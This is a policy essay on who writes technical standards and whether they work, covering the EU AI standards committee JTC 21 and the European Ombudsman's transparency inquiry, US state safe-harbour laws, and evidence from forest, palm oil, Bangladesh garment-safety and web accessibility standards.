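Corporate Europe Observatory counted JTC 21's members and found that most came from companies and consultancies. After seven months of asking the European Commission about the committee, it complained about the Commission on 16 July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to the code of conduct, which keeps the experts' affiliations secret.

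The complaint relied on both court rulings. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if harmonised standards are law and the Commission oversees how standards bodies write them, the Commission has to ensure that the process respects the rule of law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

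The European Ombudsman's letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025. In it, Anjinho asked the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produced and how, and that this was difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In *James Elliott*, the Court had said that the Commission subjected their work to "detailed monitoring".

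The Commission made some concessions in its reply of 12 February 2026. It objected that the quotation was incomplete, since the same answer had mentioned its power to reject a standard, but it now confirmed that it was responsible for detailed monitoring before, during and after drafting. It also listed changes it had made since *James Elliott*, such as moving the references from the Official Journal's notices section to its legislation section. That move lends some support to the complainants' view of what these texts are.

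The Commission conceded much less on openness. It said that CEN and CENELEC were private organisations that set their own procedures, and that publishing working documents might damage their business model. Copyright is a reasonable ground for withholding a draft that CEN hopes to sell, but a list of the experts' employers has no obvious commercial value. The Commission had earlier also mentioned data protection, which is a better reason for not naming individuals.

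The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the work, but she was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

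The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so.

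Corporate Europe Observatory therefore lost on the formal question but won some support on the issue it cared about. The decision is good evidence that the Commission takes its review seriously, since the Ombudsman's staff had inspected internal documents. The Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies, so the decision doesn't judge JTC 21. She suggested only that the Commission encourage others to act, and her suggestions aren't binding.

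In its next request, the Commission could require the six-monthly reports to include the number of experts from each type of employer, and require CEN and CENELEC to publish the reports. The standards bodies could refuse the request, but they would lose work that the Commission partly funds.

### A new standardisation regulation

The Commission has a bigger opportunity in its proposal to repeal and replace Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's basic law on standard-setting. It published the proposal on 6 October 2026, seven weeks before the Ombudsman's decision. Adach (2026) welcomed it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a Brussels group that works on open technology.

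The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines. The proposal would also clarify when common specifications can replace a missing standard, let companies use some outside technical specifications, allow other standards organisations to contribute, and make it easier for small firms to take part.

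Opening the system to other organisations could change who writes the rules. A body such as the IEEE might suit an academic whose national committee is inactive, but it might also suit a company that dislikes the European committees. The effect on bias standards would depend on whether the new organisations had to meet conditions on participation at least as strict as those for the existing ones.

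The proposal would also let companies use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its main reason for keeping drafts closed is that they have no legal effect before citation. That reason would no longer hold for an unfinished text on which a company could rely. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so they could add a right to see such texts and to know who wrote them.

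### American safe harbours

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU's presumption for AI. Some states have instead offered legal protection to companies that follow a recognised framework, which the states do not review first.

Colorado went furthest with its AI Act of 2024, which would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Meeting the Act's specific duties would have created a rebuttable presumption that a company had taken such care. The Act also included a defence for companies that found a violation through their own testing or review, corrected it, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

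Colorado would therefore have given legal weight to the same international standard that the Commission found unsuitable. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Colorado's attorney general would have asked whether a company had been careful, and a well-run management system is some evidence of that, while the Commission asked whether the standard met the requirements of Article 17. But the objection about risk applies in both places, because a company can carefully manage the risks to itself while its tool rejects women for no good reason.

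Colorado's legislature postponed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it before its main duties had applied. The new law, due to start in January 2027, concentrates on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. It drops both the general duty of care and the presumption. A rejected applicant may well find an explanation more useful than a company's certificate, although an explanation of one decision won't reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions.

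Texas still has a safe harbour. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through its own testing or review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. Applicants lose less from this safe harbour than they would have from Colorado's, but only because the Texas law gives them less protection. It forbids using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone doesn't prove that intent.

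A California bill, SB 813, proposed by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have relied on private bodies much more heavily. The state's attorney general would have licensed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each would have written its own safety requirements, checked AI systems against them and certified those that passed. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence.

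JTC 21 writes standards but certifies nobody, and the Commission reviews each standard before it has any legal effect. Under SB 813, the state would mainly have reviewed the certifying bodies instead. Supporters hoped that several licensed bodies would compete to find better ways of testing and would update their requirements faster than a legislature could. The risk was that developers, who would have chosen their certifier, would leave a body that failed too many systems for a more lenient one. The attorney general could have revoked a lenient body's licence, but would first have had to detect the leniency.

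The bill would have done little about bias, since losing a job opportunity is neither a personal injury nor damage to property. It stalled in the state Senate's appropriations committee in 2025. Supporters have since promoted similar bodies as "independent verification organisations". The new name is more accurate, because a body can check AI systems competently without giving job applicants or anyone else outside the industry a say in what it checks for.

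## Effectiveness: labour, forestry and palm oil standards

A certificate can protect a company in court even if the standard behind it has changed nothing. The effects of standards are easier to measure in forestry, palm oil and clothing than in AI, because multi-stakeholder bodies have worked in some of those industries since the 1990s and researchers have had time to study the results.

### Uptake, compliance and effect

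A standard can succeed or fail on three separate tests: whether organisations adopt it (uptake), whether adopters meet its requirements (compliance), and whether outcomes are better than they would have been without it (effect).

Palm oil illustrates the difference between uptake, compliance and effect. In the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), companies and civil society groups agree on rules for plantations. By 2017 certified growers produced about a fifth of the world's palm oil, which is high uptake for a voluntary scheme. Those growers complied if they left primary forest standing, as the rules require, but the standard affected forests only if they would otherwise have cleared some of them.

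Uptake is the easiest of the three to count. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a review of 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, found that they often present the number of factories audited or countries covered as evidence of "impact". Even perfect compliance may achieve nothing if the standard is weak, for example if its bias clause requires only a review and a written reason.

### Why certified firms look better

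Comparing firms that follow a standard with other firms usually overstates the standard's effect, because firms that already meet most of its requirements can join most cheaply.

Suppose 100 companies of equal size sell hiring tools. Twenty are careful, and their tools wrongly reject 10% of qualified women. The other 80 are careless, and theirs wrongly reject 30%. A new bias standard lowers the rate by two percentage points for any company that adopts it. Sixteen of the careful companies adopt it, but only four of the careless ones do.

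| | Wrongful rejections before | Wrongful rejections after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 companies that adopt the standard | 14% | 12% |
| 80 companies that do not | 29% | 29% |
| All 100 companies | 26% | 25.6% |

The standard lowers the share of qualified women that adopters wrongly reject by two percentage points. The average across the market falls by less than half a point because so few careless companies joined. The standards body could still truthfully announce that its adopters wrongly reject 12% of qualified women while other companies reject 29%, but 15 points of that 17-point gap existed before anyone adopted the standard.

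With figures from before and after adoption, an evaluator can compare changes instead of levels. Here the adopters improve by two points and the others stay the same, so the comparison gives the right answer. The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the standard.

Another method, matching, compares each adopter with a similar company that did not adopt. Careful adopters end up at 8% and careful non-adopters at 10%. This again gives the right answer, but the evaluator has to know which companies were careful. The most reliable method is to choose at random which companies must follow the standard, but standards bodies can rarely do this because adoption is voluntary.

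### Forest certification

Researchers can get satellite images of forests without the owner's consent, so they have been able to study Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification fairly rigorously. *Inviting oversight* compared FSC-certified forests in two states in the Brazilian Amazon, Pará and Rondônia, with uncertified forests that the authorities had also designated for sustainable management, using data from 2001 to 2019. After allowing for systematic differences between the two groups at the start, the researchers found that certification made deforestation less likely.

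Results elsewhere vary. *Do forest concessions decrease deforestation*, a paper on the Congo Basin, summarises earlier work. In Indonesia, FSC certification reduced deforestation and improved the welfare of nearby households. In another evaluation of certified logging concessions, the estimated effects changed over time and were rarely statistically different from zero. Researchers who matched certified and uncertified forests in Mexico detected no effect on deforestation, and studies of Peru and Cameroon found no evidence of one.

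A study can find no effect even when certification had one, because the sample may be too small or the study may measure the wrong thing. For example, FSC rules cover how a company logs, but a badly logged forest can still look like forest in satellite images. Those images also can't show whether a logging crew has helmets or whether a local community agreed to the work.

Researchers compared three schemes for limiting deforestation in Chile. The FSC, which has equal chambers for economic, environmental and social members, reduced deforestation more than the two schemes that were friendlier to industry. This is some of the best evidence that a standards body's composition affects what it achieves, but it covers only three schemes in one country, and the schemes differed in their rules as well as in who wrote them.

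### Palm oil and deforestation

The most detailed evaluation of the RSPO covers Indonesia, the largest palm oil producer. In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017) studied 2,331 plantations and counted 163 as certified, including some whose mills had only announced that they intended to become certified. They matched these with similar uncertified plantations and used satellite images to compare forest loss between 2001 and 2015.

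After certification, the plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year. They would have lost an estimated 9.8% without it, so certification reduced the rate by about a third. The estimated reduction in primary forest was about 36%, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

By 2015, certified plantations had lost 84% of the forest they had in 2000, while uncertified ones had lost 38%. This difference is poor evidence that certification harmed forests, because the certified plantations were generally older and about 97% of their losses came before certification began.

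RSPO-certified plantations had far fewer fires after 2009, but the gap had opened several years before certification, so the researchers rejected certification as the cause. They also found that certification had no effect on forest clearing on peatland, although that sample was small.

The one-third reduction saved little forest because most of the plantations that joined the standard had little left to protect. Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification saved 21 square kilometres of forest, while certified plantations lost another 91. Indonesian oil palm plantations still contained about 38,000 square kilometres of forest in 2015, less than 1% of it on certified land.

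Some companies may also have cleared forest early so that it would be gone before the rules applied. The main estimate matches plantations on their deforestation up to 2008, four years after the RSPO's founding. Matching them only up to 2003 shows 36% more deforestation than expected on certified plantations between eight and four years before certification. It shows 20% less afterwards, but that difference could be due to chance. The companies may just have been finishing new plantations. If they cleared early to avoid the rules, however, the standard partly shifted deforestation to an earlier date rather than preventing it, and the 33% figure overstates the standard's benefit.

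The standard's rules also limited its effect, because a 2013 compromise between companies and civil society groups allowed growers to clear some logged and degraded forest. In Mongabay's *RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017), Carlson said the standard was not sufficient for companies that had promised zero deforestation. The RSPO adopted stricter rules on forests and peat in 2018, so these results don't show what the current standard achieves.

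Later evidence on the RSPO's audits is less encouraging, particularly on labour. In December 2020 the US customs agency blocked imports from Sime Darby Plantation, a major certified producer, over suspected forced labour. The RSPO replied that its review of the company's audits "did not generate any red flags", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *RSPO publishes statement on US 'Withhold Release Order' against Sime Darby Plantations*. In January 2022 the agency formally found that the company's palm oil was made with forced labour.

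An independent review of the RSPO's checking system similarly concluded that the uneven quality of assessors "continues to discredit the certification system", according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Sustainable palm oil watchdog's credibility questioned by independent review*. Outsiders can use satellite images to find a cleared forest that an auditor overlooked, but they have no such way to find out that an employer has taken workers' passports.

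### Factory codes and audits

Clothing brands began adopting codes of conduct for their suppliers in the 1990s, after campaigns against sweatshops. Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman (2020), in *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?*, report that evaluations of these codes found mixed and often disappointing results. The codes mainly improved outcomes such as minimum wages and health, and did little for the right to form a union. They seldom reached subcontractors, and some suppliers resented them enough to deceive the auditors.

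The best-known failure involved SA8000, a labour standard owned by Social Accountability International, an American non-profit. In August 2012 the Italian certification firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, to the standard. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but a safety audit is supposed to identify locked exits regardless of how a fire might start.

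The disaster suggests that a certificate is poor evidence of compliance when auditors rely on occasional visits, though one case can't show whether SA8000 factories are safer than others on average. Managers who know when an auditor is coming can hide violations, for example by unlocking the doors for the day. MSI Integrity found that most of the initiatives it reviewed did not require any unannounced audits or spot checks.

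The Fair Labor Association assesses brands as well as conditions in factories, which makes sense because a brand that demands low prices and quick delivery contributes to the long hours auditors find. But trade unions have had no part in running the association. Bennett Freeman, an early board member, counts this among its flaws in *Time to Bury MSIs?*, an essay for Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* calls its accreditation programme effective, but gives no figures on whether working conditions have improved.

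### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. The following month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, along with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. Brands and unions each held half the votes on its governing committee, and factory owners had none. The committee had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

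Two features distinguished the Accord from earlier codes. It was a contract, so a brand that broke its commitments could face legal action in its home country. It also made its 200 brands act together against dangerous factories, which mattered because an owner could afford to lose one customer but probably not all of them. An independent team inspected each factory and set deadlines for repairs. If the owner refused to make them, the factory received a notice, then a warning, and finally lost the business of every brand in the Accord.

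Some North American brands would not accept legally binding commitments of this kind and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It also inspected factories and required repairs, but no union signed it.

The compliance figures for the Accord are high but hard to compare. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* reports that inspectors found over 140,000 hazards at more than 1,600 factories, and that owners have eliminated most of them. IndustriALL (2025), one of the global unions that signed, reported over 66,000 inspections, with 92% of hazards fixed. A year later, its *Thirteen years on* put these figures at over 48,000 and 81%. A running total of inspections can't fall, so the two statements must count different things. In April 2026, the International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* acknowledged that hundreds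 of factories had still not finished their repairs.

### What evaluations of Bangladesh found

Three studies tested for effects, each with a different comparison. In 2017 Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman surveyed 1,500 workers from 240 factories at the workers' homes, where managers could not influence the answers. Of the 1,246 workers whose factories belonged to the Accord, the Alliance or both, 92% said building safety had improved since Rana Plaza, compared with 53% of the other workers. Health and safety committees were also more common in member factories (96% against 60%).

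The affiliated factories were much larger, and large factories that sell directly to foreign brands tend to have better conditions anyway. Safer factories can also attract large buyers (International Growth Centre, 2025), which may be another selection effect. When Kabeer and colleagues allowed for factory size, workers in affiliated factories were still more likely to report better building safety and training, but basic pay was no different. The survey has no figures from before 2013, so it relies on workers' memories. It also can't separate the effects of the Accord from those of the Alliance, because most of the workers were in factories that belonged to both.

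Only one of the three studies uses random assignment to deal with selection. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with 29 foreign buyers in the Alliance to enforce a Bangladeshi law that requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories for enforcement. Compliance with the law rose significantly, and safety indicators showed a small but statistically significant improvement, according to VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*. Because the factories were chosen at random and had not volunteered, differences in owners' attitudes can't explain the result.

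The third study, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), covered the whole garment industry. It used national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with a weighted combination of workers in other industries that had followed similar trends before the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose at first, but three years after Rana Plaza they were about 20% below the level expected from the comparison. These results combine the effects of the Accord, the Alliance, a higher minimum wage and everything else that followed the disaster.

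Wages may have fallen because factory owners paid for most of the repairs, while brands funded the inspections. Kabeer and colleagues cite research showing that between 2011 and 2016 the prices buyers paid fell by 10.7% for clothes exported to the United States and by about 9% for those exported to Europe. The Accord required brands to agree terms that made repairs affordable for their suppliers, but many evidently did not. Although the contract was binding, this requirement was harder to enforce than those that cost the factories money.

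All three studies found improvements in safety or working conditions, so it is reasonable to conclude that the reforms as a whole improved safety. None of the studies directly compares the Accord with the Alliance, so they don't show that the Accord did better, although many campaigners believe it did and its legal terms were stronger.

### When factory owners joined the board

Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government opposed the Accord's independence, and in 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over its work in the country. Factory owners gained seats on the board, and the unions' share of the votes fell from half to a third.

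*Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by Clean Clothes Campaign and two other labour rights groups, reports that the council cut off 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. Fewer factories may have been dangerous, but the board had also given extra time to those that showed "willingness" or had fixed 90% of the original hazards, even if the remaining 10% included a missing fire alarm. According to the minutes of a 2023 board meeting, it was now "much easier" for factories to get out of the warning process.

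The penalty also weakened in practice. Of the 57 factories the council had cut off by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least 13 were shipping to brands that had signed the Accord. The memo comes from groups that want the factory owners to have less power, but its figures are based on customs records and the council's own documents, which are much better evidence than the groups' opinion of the owners.

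The change made the board more multi-stakeholder by adding the factories that had to do the work, but enforcement apparently weakened. Factory owners had a fair claim to be heard on whether a deadline was realistic, but that doesn't mean they should vote on the penalties for missing it. Similarly, a bias standards body could let developers help write the tests but not vote on whether a particular tool has failed.

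### The MSI Integrity review

Critics of multi-stakeholder standards often rely on MSI Integrity's review, which draws on a decade of research that began at Harvard Law School. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and read more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures. The 40 initiatives they reviewed included the FSC, the RSPO, the Fair Labor Association, Social Accountability International and the Global Network Initiative, but not the Bangladesh Accord.

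MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment has failed" and that the initiatives are not effective tools for protecting people from abuses or compensating victims. It accepted that they can be useful places for companies and civil society groups to learn and build trust. Its main evidence concerns how they work:

- Only 13% of the initiatives that disclose who sits on their main governing body include the people their standards are supposed to protect, such as farm workers.
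- Almost a third have no procedure through which those people can complain.
- Of the 27 with a complaints procedure, seven disclose the outcomes of individual complaints.
- Of the 20 oldest initiatives, five had directly measured their effects on those people in the previous five years.

The review is strong evidence that most of the initiatives can't reliably detect or remedy abuse. It is weaker evidence about how much they reduce abuse, because it doesn't estimate how much would have occurred without them. An initiative that never measures its results might still prevent some harm. But organisations that ask governments and consumers to rely on their labels should be able to show what the labels achieve.

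The Fair Labor Association objected that the review started from the "faulty premise" that such initiatives are a permanent substitute for government regulation. But MSI Integrity argued that governments should not treat the initiatives as a substitute, and the association agrees that more regulation is needed, so the two disagree less than the objection suggests.

Freeman, who also co-founded the Global Network Initiative, thought it premature to give up on these bodies. He called them a starting point where governments would not act, and pointed to procedures that make companies account for themselves to human rights groups. He conceded that their direct effects are hard to demonstrate, especially when success means an abuse never happened. Vaccine researchers face the same difficulty and handle it with comparison groups.

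In its *Response to MSI Integrity report*, ISEAL, the association of sustainability standards, pointed to a library of more than 700 studies and said the review could have done more to distinguish between initiatives. The second point is fair, since a body that certifies forests has little in common with one that advises internet companies. The number of studies matters less than their design, because 700 simple comparisons of volunteers with non-volunteers would all have the selection problem. ISEAL also accepted that standards alone have limits on complex issues such as human rights, which is close to MSI Integrity's main conclusion.

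The review was about human rights, so the measured benefits for forests don't contradict it. The combined evidence suggests that voluntary standards can modestly improve outcomes that outsiders can see, but do worse when the only witnesses are people who may be afraid to speak.

### What carries over to software

Buyers' insistence on compliance is the single feature with the best evidence, which comes from Boudreau's experiment. Workers in Bangladesh also seem to think it matters. When Kabeer and colleagues asked them why their factories had changed, 88% mentioned pressure from buyers and 0.4% mentioned pressure from trade unions, even though unions had negotiated the Accord.

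Employers buy hiring tools, so they could apply the same pressure, especially if many of them refused together to buy a tool that failed a test. Software is also cheaper to fix in one respect, because a developer can correct a tool once and send the update to every customer, whereas each factory needs its own fire doors. But employers have less reason to act. Clothing brands fear that photographs will link them to a collapsed factory, while few job applicants know which software rejected them. Some employers may prefer a tool that marks applicants down for career breaks.

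Binding duties are easy to write into a software contract. A group of employers could promise trade unions and equality groups to stop buying any tool that failed an agreed test, and let those groups sue them if they broke the promise. An equality group would be enforcing the contract for applicants who aren't its members, unlike the unions that signed the Accord, which had members in the factories. The Accord's experience with prices also suggests that the contract should state who pays for testing and repairs, with an amount or a formula.

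Independent inspection needs the most adaptation. An engineer can see a cracked pillar or a locked exit during a visit, but an inspector can't see bias by visiting a software company's office. Bias appears only in results across many applicants, so the inspector needs records of whom the tool selected and which groups they belonged to. If the developer chooses the records, it can leave out the customer with the worst figures. An unannounced visit wouldn't solve this, but a right to collect records directly from a random sample of employers might.

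Software also has some advantages for an inspector. A factory auditor sees one building on one day, whereas a tester can run thousands of invented CVs through a hiring tool, varying one detail at a time, and repeat the test exactly. But a developer might submit a different version from the one it sells, or change the tool a week after it passes. The inspector would need to test the version employers use and retest it after significant updates.

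Outsiders can do some of this without permission, much as researchers use satellites to check plantations. They can send matched applications to employers and count the replies, but this is slow and can't easily separate the tool's decision from the recruiter's. A standard could make outside checks much easier by requiring developers to provide a test account that accepts invented applicants.

Complaint channels are the part of labour standards that transfers least well to AI. Kabeer and colleagues found that 75% of workers in affiliated factories reported better opportunities to complain since Rana Plaza, compared with 39% elsewhere. A garment worker knows that the exit is locked and may only need a safe way to report it, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. She would first need a notice that a tool had assessed her and an explanation of the main reasons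 for her rejection. Recruiters and the developer's engineers are more likely to notice a pattern across applicants, so a complaints procedure for hiring software should be open to them and protect them from retaliation.

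## Effectiveness: web and internet standards

Websites resemble AI more closely than factories or plantations do. They are software, and anyone can test a public page without asking its owner. Three sets of rules on how technology companies treat people have existed long enough to judge. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to build a website that disabled people can use. Do Not Track would have let people refuse online tracking. The Global Network Initiative's principles cover government demands for censorship and private data.

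### Writing the accessibility guidelines

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the closest precedent for a technical standard against discrimination, because an inaccessible web page can exclude people on a protected ground, disability, as a biased hiring tool might. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a web page aloud, but it works only if the page's code contains text for it to read. If an online job application labels its boxes only with pictures, a blind applicant can't fill it in.

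The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation that writes many of the web's technical standards, published the first version of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines in 1999. Versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 followed in 2008, 2018 and 2023. Companies pay to join the W3C, but it can invite independent experts to join a working group for free. The group behind version 2.0 included employees of Adobe, Google, IBM, Microsoft and SAP, as well as people from the US Access Board, a federal agency, and a university research centre on disability and technology. Disability groups and members of the public could read the drafts for free and comment on them, which is more than outsiders can do at JTC 21 for most of the process.

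The group wanted requirements that different testers would judge in the same way, and this left some people's needs largely outside the standard. In 2006 Lisa Seeman, an accessibility expert, filed a formal objection that the draft claimed to cover learning disabilities and cognitive limitations but did not. A W3C task force has since written separate guidance on matters such as clear organisation of content. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) notes that this guidance goes beyond what the standard can test.

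### One requirement, worked through

WCAG consists of "success criteria", each a requirement that a page either meets or fails. Each criterion has one of three levels, A, AA or AAA. To conform at level AA, a page must meet all applicable A and AA criteria. Most laws that use WCAG require level AA.

One AA criterion covers the contrast between text and its background. The tester first calculates each colour's relative luminance, a measure of brightness that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The contrast ratio is then:

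(luminance of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (luminance of the darker colour + 0.05)

Black text on white has a contrast ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5, and large text needs at least 3. The light grey #999999, which many designers like, has a luminance of about 0.319. Its ratio on a white page is 1.05 / 0.369, or 2.85, so it fails at any size. For ordinary text, the darker grey #767676 passes at 4.54, but #777777, one shade lighter, fails at 4.48.

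Nobody could see the difference between those last two greys, so the exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The W3C chose 4.5 to compensate for the contrast sensitivity that people with roughly 20/40 vision tend to lose. It put a stricter ratio of 7, for people with about 20/80 vision, in level AAA. A law that requires level AA therefore makes a value judgement, because it accepts that some people with poor sight will struggle.

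A minimum contrast ratio for text is much easier to agree on than a minimum impact ratio. Higher contrast helps some readers and seldom makes a page worse for others, whereas equalising one fairness measure usually worsens another. A developer can also test contrast from the page alone, without data on which users are disabled, and the number of visitors doesn't affect how easy the test is.

### What a scanner cannot find

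Software can check contrast, but many other criteria require judgement. Images, for example, need a text alternative that a screen reader can read out. A scanner can detect missing text, but it may pass text such as "image" or a file name, which is useless to a blind person. Other problems, such as a pop-up that people can't close without a mouse, appear only when someone uses the page.

Independent analyses cited in *Flow-A11y* (2026) estimate that scanners which apply fixed rules reliably detect about 30–57% of WCAG failures. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* cites a study in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered. If both findings applied to the same website, a scanner would detect about 15–29% of a blind user's problems. This range is rough because the findings come from different samples, but a clean scan is clearly weak evidence that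 a site is accessible.

AI agents that click through a page may narrow the gap. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) describes a system with 40 specialised agents, 39 of them for the 50 level A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.1. It cautions that covering a criterion does not prove that the agent detects every failure. Someone must also write down what the agents should look for. The W3C publishes test rules, but *InterA11y* (2026) found them incomplete, especially on interaction, for ten criteria that often need manual or interactive testing. It identified 58 more rules.

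### How the guidelines entered law

The W3C can't make anyone follow WCAG. In Europe, WCAG gets its legal force through EN 301 549, a standard that ETSI, CEN and CENELEC write together. It incorporates WCAG's criteria for websites and adds requirements for other technology, such as ticket machines. The first version, from 2014, used WCAG 2.0, and the 2021 version uses WCAG 2.1, according to arc42's *EN 301 549*. Public-sector websites and apps that meet the 2021 version are presumed to comply with the EU's Web Accessibility Directive.

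Since 28 June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has imposed similar duties on many private businesses, including online shops and banks. A new version of EN 301 549, based on WCAG 2.2, came out on 2 September 2026. Its requirements include a minimum size for buttons and an alternative to dragging things across the screen. The National Disability Authority (2026), an Irish public body, explains that this is the first version designed with the Act in mind. The new version will give a presumption of conformity with both laws once the Commission cites it.

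The authority expected the citation on 16 December 2026. *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!* (Luken, 2026), an updated article from the accessibility company Deque, now gives 22 January 2027. If that date holds, WCAG 2.2 will have taken more than three years to gain this status, and businesses will have spent almost 19 months under the Act without a cited standard designed for it. The new standard is useful to disability groups even before it is cited. In *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*, Antonucci Rezende (2026) writes for the European Disability Forum that they can use it to show that accessibility is a set of practical characteristics rather than a vague objective.

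The United States has been slower. The Department of Justice began work on web accessibility rules in 2010, abandoned them in 2017 and revived them in 2023. In April 2024 it required state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that date, the Department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave them another year and moved the deadline for smaller governments to April 2028.

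The department said it had overestimated both the staff and the technology available to these governments. It had hoped software would do more of the work of repairing inaccessible content, but concluded that generative AI could not yet do this reliably at scale. Accessibility organisations had argued that even complex learning software can be made accessible, especially when developers plan for it from the start. The department replied that this did not show governments could do so in time.

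The department also objected that governments lack fair notice of what the law requires. The rule adopts the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1, but the W3C's page links to explanations that the W3C can change at any time. This objection seems overstated, because the W3C presents those pages as guidance and the 2018 criteria stay fixed. Still, a committee that wants laws to refer to its standards could avoid the argument by publishing a dated copy of its explanations with each standard.

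The National Federation of the Blind (2026) sued on 21 May over this delay and a similar one by the health department. It argued that both agencies had acted without first seeking public comment and had not properly considered the harm to people relying on the original dates.

### A million home pages

Every year WebAIM, an American non-profit, runs an automated accessibility test on the home pages of the million most popular websites. The results for 2026 were worse than those for 2025. The figures below come from WebAIM (2025), except those for 2026, which come from *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), a summary by the web development company Agiledrop.

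| Home pages | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one detected WCAG failure | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| With low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| With an image lacking alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| With an unlabelled form field | 48.2% | 51% |
| Average detected errors per page | 51 | 56.1 |
| Average elements per page | 1,257 | 1,437 |

The share of pages with a failure was 97.8% in 2019 and has fallen by less than two percentage points in the seven years since. Ott (2026) suggests in *This, Still Not for Everyone* that a statistician would treat the latest rise as normal variation. With a million pages, chance alone would hardly ever move the figure by a whole point, though the list of popular sites also changes from year to year.

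Pages also grew by 14%, and errors per element fell slightly, from 4.1% to 3.9%. WebAIM considers this ratio unreliable because adding hundreds of harmless elements lowers it without removing any barriers, and a disabled visitor still has to deal with 56 errors instead of 51.

The headline figure comes from a strict test, since a single low-contrast caption is enough to fail a page. In 2025, 23.4% of pages had five or fewer detected errors. Six types of error, including low contrast and missing labels, account for 96% of those detected, and the same six have been the most common for years. They are also among the easiest to fix, so ignorance of how to fix them can't be the main reason they persist.

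### Why the law has not fixed the web

Part of the explanation is that the laws apply to fewer websites than the number of laws suggests. WebAIM's list includes websites from around the world, while the American rule covers only state and local governments, and its deadlines have not yet arrived. The European Accessibility Act had applied for about eight months when WebAIM ran its 2026 scan.

Websites also change constantly, so a shop can repair its home page in March and break it again in April by installing an advertising banner. According to Agiledrop, WebAIM suggests that reliance on third-party code and AI-assisted coding contributed to the latest rise. In a separate benchmark, dozens of AI models built web pages from prompts that didn't mention accessibility. Some produced fairly clean code, while others made serious errors. A model maker could prevent errors on many sites at once by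 improving the code its model writes by default.

Incentives are probably the main reason websites remain inaccessible. An inaccessible online shop loses some disabled customers but may never notice, and it saves the cost of repairs until someone complains. WebAIM (2026) argues more broadly that the barriers persist partly because organisations easily overlook their effect on disabled people.

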